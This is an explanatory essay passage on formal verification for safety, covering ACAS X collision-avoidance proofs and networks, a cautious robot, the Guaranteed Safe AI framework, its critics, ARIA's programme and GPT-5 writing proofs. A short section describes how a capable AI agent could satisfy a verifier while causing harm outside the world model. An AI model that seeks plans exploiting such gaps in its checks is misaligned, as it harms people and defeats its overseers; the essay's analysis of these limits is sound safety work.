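A yes-or-no proof needs such narrow limits because one improbable sequence of accelerations is enough to make it fail. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, instead calculated an upper limit on the probability of an NMAC. They used similar networks that also handle climbing and descending intruders, and a model pilot who accelerates the wrong way 20% of the time after an advisory. Starting 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation, the probability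 is below 6.05% from every state they covered. This limit is for the worst starting state and is not an estimate of the usual risk. The calculation took about ten days. The guarantee is still weak, and it holds only if the assumed probabilities are right.

### Checking a network against a control envelope

A runtime monitor checks each action as it happens. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) introduced VerSAILLE, which makes the same check in advance for every possible input. It takes a control envelope with a finished dL proof and uses ModelPlex to derive the formula for permitted actions. A solver then searches for a state that satisfies the proof's invariant but in which the network outputs a forbidden action. If no such state exists, the safety theorem also holds for the network, for unlimited time. This method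 avoids having to analyze the network and the aircraft's motion together.

The search is possible because the neurons in these networks output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once we fix which neurons output zero, the network is a linear formula. The inputs therefore fall into regions with one such formula each, which existing tools can search. But those tools can handle only straight boundaries, and the edges of the safe regions are partly parabolas. Teuber and colleagues enclose the curves between straight segments, run the tools, and then recheck each suspect region with exact arithmetic to remove false alarms.

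They first tried this on a network that keeps one car behind another. About 3% of its inputs led to unsafe actions, some of which ended in crashes. After training it further on the regions where it had failed, they could prove it safe except when the cars were almost touching, when an emergency brake could take over.

For aircraft, they tested eight networks from earlier research on ACAS X, each with 270 neurons and each for a different previous advisory. They used the envelope from Jeannin and colleagues' Theorem 1. The networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" were proved safe against intruders in level flight, in about 20 minutes each. The other six each had between 5,259 and 49,428 counterexample regions. In one case, the advice reversed from a climb of at least 1,500 feet per minute to an equally strong descent, which led to an NMAC 6 seconds later.

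This does not contradict the 2019 result, which concerned different networks and used a different standard. Julian and Kochenderfer considered only states that an encounter could reach when the networks give the advice and the pilot stays within fixed limits. Teuber and colleagues considered every state that satisfies the invariant, between 6 and 40 seconds before a possible NMAC, and every pilot response that complies with the advisory. Because Theorem 1 requires each advisory to be safe even if the pilot follows it forever, some of their counterexamples may be advisories that a later advisory could correct.

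The two successes are also limited. Teuber and colleagues ignored the "clear of conflict" output, so a network that always gave that advisory would pass. The networks also work as a set, so if the safe network for "do not climb" advises a climb, one of the six networks that failed makes the next decision. When the group looked at intruders that were climbing or descending, even a partial search found unsafe advice from the two networks that had passed.

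## Can the same method make advanced AI provably safe?

In *André Platzer on Verifying Cyber-Physical Systems*, an interview MIRI published on 15 February 2014, Platzer presented his method as a way to check machines that act in the physical world, such as trains, robots and aircraft. He did not propose a way to prove a general AI safe. But when the interviewer, Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, asked which tools would give high assurance for the highly autonomous systems of the future, Platzer used ACAS X to explain why such assurance is hard to get.

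Muehlhauser had quoted a 1999 article by Levitt about robots that work outdoors, on roads and in homes. Commercial robots mostly ran on feedback rules, which require an advance model of everything relevant that can happen. Levitt argued that nobody could write such a model for an open environment, and that halting a robot at every surprise would be impractical or even unsafe. Robots would therefore need decision theory, a way of choosing actions by weighing how likely and how valuable their outcomes are.

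Platzer agreed that robots face uncertainty, but pointed out that decision theory needs even more models. The designer has to specify what the robot believes at the start, how perception changes those beliefs, and how bad each action would be in each state. Platzer called it inconclusive to argue "that the cure to using models is to use more models".

Platzer used ACAS X as his example because its Markov decision process is decision theory in practice. Even with an objective as simple-sounding as "no collisions ever", the designers had to decide how heavily to penalize a needless alert and what to assume about how intruders and pilots would behave. Years of skilled work had gone into the design, yet Platzer had still seen an "optimal" interim version that nobody would want.

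### The robot that avoided doorways

Platzer's group had proved a controller for a ground robot safe, but the postdocs who tried it found it too cautious because it avoided narrow doorways. In the group's model, obstacles could move anywhere, up to a maximum speed, so one could always come quickly around the door frame from where the robot couldn't see. Nobody had programmed the robot to avoid doorways; that behavior followed from the safety conditions in the proof.

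A month later, the group saw a dry run of a different controller, built without verification. It hit obstacles because its designers had treated all of them as stationary. A version that allowed for moving obstacles still had collisions. Its designers had correctly assumed that walls don't move, but had overlooked that a corner can hide a moving obstacle. The designers confirmed that partly hidden obstacles had caused trouble in practice.

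A hypothetical robot that travels at 2 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s² needs 1 second and 1 meter to stop. A person approaching at 2 m/s covers another 2 meters in that second, so the robot must see 3 meters of clear floor to stop before contact. If it can see only 1.5 meters, it has to slow to about 1.15 m/s.

The proof exposed the problem only because the model let obstacles move. If the group had modelled only stationary obstacles, its theorem would have been just as valid, but the robot could have hit people. Platzer concluded that verification reduces the question of whether a system is correct to whether its model is right. He separates verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"). To help with validation, his colleagues test whether a model has mundane properties that any sensible version should have.

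MIRI had taken a similar position a few months earlier in *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), which gives two reasons why no system is provably safe in the strongest sense: the specification may omit something people care about, and the proof may contain a mistake. Cryptography has examples of both. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that breaking his encryption scheme was as hard as factoring a large number, but an attacker who could trick the user into decrypting a chosen message could break it much more easily. A signature scheme from 2007 came with a four-page security proof that contained an error, and other researchers broke the scheme two years later.

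A small trusted core like KeYmaera X's greatly reduces the second risk but not the first. MIRI still considered proofs necessary for a self-improving AI, and suggested that engineers might need to verify only the AI's top layer of control.

### World model, specification and verifier

Ten years after the interview, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed a general framework with the same structure as the ACAS X proofs. A world model describes how an AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification within the model, or at least a sound upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

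In Theorem 1, the world model is the equations for two aircraft, the specification is that no NMAC occurs, and the verifier is KeYmaera. Dalrymple and colleagues grade specifications from 0 to 7 and verifiers from 0 to 10. By their definitions, the ACAS X specification is level 3, a hand-written rule for a limited property, and its verifier is level 9, a sound proof too long for people to check by reading. They also require the world model to cover all future effects that are relevant to the specification. The straight-flight model doesn't, because it leaves out intruders that maneuver.

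A proof within an imperfect model can still support a claim about the real world. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps stays safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 in 1,000 and each step lasts one second, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is 98% for a 20-second encounter, but less than 3% for an hour. A 99% guarantee for a year would require an ε of about 1 in 3 billion. ACAS X has an advantage here because aircraft encounters are short.

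### Defining harm

The ACAS X specification fits on one line, |r| > R ∨ |h| > H, but it doesn't rule out a system that alerts constantly, which the designers didn't want. A similar specification for a chatbot would have to define "no harm", which Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge is difficult. People disagree about what counts as harm, and whether advice causes any may depend on many facts about the person who follows it. A simpler measure may track harm well in ordinary situations but stop tracking it once a capable system optimizes for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

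Their main way to avoid this problem is to prove something narrower. They suggest DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI hardware that provably works only in certain places or for a limited time. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds criticizes a much broader idea, that synthesis machines should have to verify that the DNA they make is safe for humans, and attributes it to Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, thinks this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

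*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) makes a similar criticism, and a reader replied that it does not apply to the narrower proposals. The reader has a point, because proving that a machine rejects every sequence on a list requires no model of the human body. But such a proof gives no reason to think that a sequence missing from the list is harmless.

### Modelling people and living things

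A few equations describe how an aircraft climbs, but Dickson argues that most of the AI threats people worry about involve human bodies and minds, which nobody can model as precisely. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately simplified cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. *AI and World Models* (2026) adds that a safe AI's world model would need to include the social and mental worlds as well as the physical one.

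Dickson also maintains that no engineered system has a proof of good behavior in the physical world. Engineers verified software on the Perseverance Mars lander, for example, but not the landing itself. The ACAS X theorems go further because they concern the motion of the aircraft. But Dickson does expect guarantees about rough approximations of behavior over short periods, and the theorems fit that description.

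Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a proof doesn't require predicting exactly what people will do. The model can allow a set of behaviors, and the verifier then has to cover all of them. Theorem 1 does this for pilots, who may choose any acceleration that complies with the advisory. The difficulty is choosing the set. Platzer's group had to limit the speed of obstacles, because no robot can avoid something infinitely fast. It's much less clear what the limit should be for people who use a chatbot's answers. Almost no answer will pass if the model allows them to do anything, but a model that allows only typical behavior excludes the people most likely to cause harm.

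Their second reply is that if an AI could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, this would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. That seems right about how well a model can predict, but people also have to be able to inspect the model, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that accuracy and interpretability may conflict. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models suited to formal analysis from the start, but this is still mainly a research vision.

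Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only shifts the difficulty to showing that it matches reality, and would rather spend the time analyzing specific threats. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. The doorway story supports the second point, because the designers of the unverified robot had also made an assumption about walls without noticing it.

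### From small controllers to frontier models

Teuber and colleagues checked eight ACAS X networks of 270 neurons each, and six failed. Hatfield-Dodds considers even a model with a few billion parameters far too large for formal tools. Treating such a model's numbers as exact real numbers would simplify the problem, but the results wouldn't apply to the actual model, because computers round numbers.

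This is a strong objection to proofs about a model's weights, but not to checking its outputs. A runtime monitor for ACAS X does not depend on how the controller works, and Dalrymple and colleagues would likewise let an uninterpretable AI act if its outputs pass the verifier. Most of the difficulty then lies in the world model and the specification.

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark suggests having another AI extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. In a small demonstration, Tegmark and Ziming Liu trained a network to add binary numbers, converted it automatically into Python, and proved that the code adds all numbers correctly. The length of such a proof matters little, since a program of about 350 lines can check it. But addition has a short, known algorithm, and most of what a frontier model does may not have one. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software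 can match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best.

### Fallbacks and sensors

When a monitor rejects an action, it needs a safe one to use instead. Platzer wants engineers to verify these fallback actions in advance, because a correct decision that arrives half an hour late can't save a robot. The braking car can brake, but ACAS X has no proved alternative in the unresolvable states. Dalrymple and colleagues call for a trustworthy backup system, since switching off a self-driving car's controller in traffic would be dangerous. A chatbot can usually decline to answer, but an AI that balances a power grid has to keep acting because the grid needs managing at every moment.

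A monitor also depends on its measurements. The ACAS X theorems assume that the measured positions and speeds of the aircraft are exact. A monitor for a general AI might need to detect whether a person is being deceived, which no instrument measures directly.

Dickson also points out that customers can't easily tell whether a machine is the one the proof describes, and that users of an online service have no machine to inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest hardware that erases its secret keys if it detects tampering. This would help with equipment that people can certify before use, though someone would still have to inspect how it was made.

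### Actions outside the model

ACAS X can only pick an advisory from a short list, so it affects the world almost entirely by changing how fast the aircraft climbs or descends. An AI agent that writes code and sends messages can affect far more. Suppose each of its network requests looks ordinary, but together they trigger an unknown bug in a hospital's server. If the world model doesn't include that server, the damage can't violate the specification, and the verifier approves the requests.

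Greater capability may make this worse. If the verifier blocks every plan that is harmful according to the model, an AI that searches hard for ways to reach its goal may settle on a plan that causes harm the model leaves out.

One response is to restrict what the AI can do. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI that interacts only with a theorem prover and adds to a library of proved facts. It would have little opportunity to affect anything else, but it couldn't do most of the work people want from agents. Tegmark aims, more ambitiously, to make harm impossible under the laws of physics, which no AI can break, however intelligent. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that models verified against those laws would be immensely complex to compute.

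### ARIA's move to cybersecurity

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple launched to try to put these ideas into practice. ARIA's *Funded projects* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. In early 2024, ARIA planned to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

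ARIA has since dropped a planned strand of machine-learning research from the programme. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. Nora Ammann, now the programme's director, reports in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18 million moved from that strand to tools for modelling and verification. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before.

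The programme now aims to use AI agents to produce verified software and hardware, starting with cybersecurity. One possible demonstration is a verified firewall for power grids and other infrastructure that communicates over the internet. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and ARIA's *Opportunity seeds* page still listed its funding as open in early December 2026. The new goal is closer to the ACAS X work than the original goal was, because a firewall has a limited job that experts can specify.

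### When AI writes the proofs

Experts have traditionally spent a lot of time on proofs in dL. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026), Kabra, Laurent and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 write the proofs instead. GPT-5 analyzes the problem and proposes a proof script, which KeYmaera X runs. If the script fails, GPT-5 summarizes what went wrong and tries again.

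The group, which includes Platzer, chose five problems that KeYmaera X could not solve automatically, including a train with air brakes and the coolant system of a nuclear plant. GPT-5 proved all five, and the two sets of four parallel runs cost about $6 to $16 per problem. It proved only two when given the full history of failed attempts instead of a summary. A human expert had taken three days on the coolant proof, while each set of runs took less than 50 minutes. GPT-5 also helped construct control envelopes for four of the five problems, within a budget of $10 each. Its mistakes can't produce a false theorem, because KeYmaera X checks every script.

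Ordinary software could benefit in the same way. Ammann points to HACMS, a programme of the US defense research agency DARPA that used verified components such as seL4, the core of an operating system. These components withstood sustained test attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But the effort needed for proofs has scaled poorly as systems grow, and Ammann thinks AI tools could remove this obstacle.

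Writing the model is a different task, because a prover can't check whether a formula describes the intended situation. *Can Large Language Models Autoformalize Kinematics?* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) tested this skill on 20 physics problems with known answers. Each language model translated English descriptions into differential game logic, with up to three chances to fix its syntax. A program then checked whether the formula led to the known answer. When the best of five attempts was counted, OpenAI's o3 succeeded on 70% of the problems and the older GPT-4o on 20%. On the six problems that no model solved, the best attempts may have been correct but were too complex for the program to check.

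In one of their examples, the task is to find the average speed of an object that covers half a distance at one speed and the rest at two others. A faulty version of the formula modeling this problem allowed every stage to last zero seconds, so the object went nowhere and any average speed counted as correct. The check exposed the mistake because the group had supplied the textbook answer. Even the repaired formula didn't match that answer, which relied on an unstated assumption that the distance wasn't zero.

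A new safety problem has no textbook answer. If the specification has a gap like the zero-second stages, an AI can produce a correct proof of the wrong claim, and making proofs easier to produce won't prevent that. Ammann expects trust to depend mainly on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proving, and the programme funds tools to help people audit them. Dalrymple and colleagues think AI can also help by criticizing specifications or finding cases where two of them conflict.

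In 2024, Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs, but expected it to be of major help in modelling serious threats only once it was superintelligent, which would be too late. The 2025 results suggest that AI can already model simple mechanics, and newer systems are much stronger than o3. But these results are little evidence about whether AI can model people or diseases, where there is often no agreed answer to check a model against.

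Cheaper proofs may still improve models indirectly. Platzer's group learned about hidden obstacles by dropping the assumption that everything stands still and working out what the robot then had to do. At a few dollars per proof, engineers can afford to test many more assumptions this way, but they must also find out which ones are true where the machine will operate.
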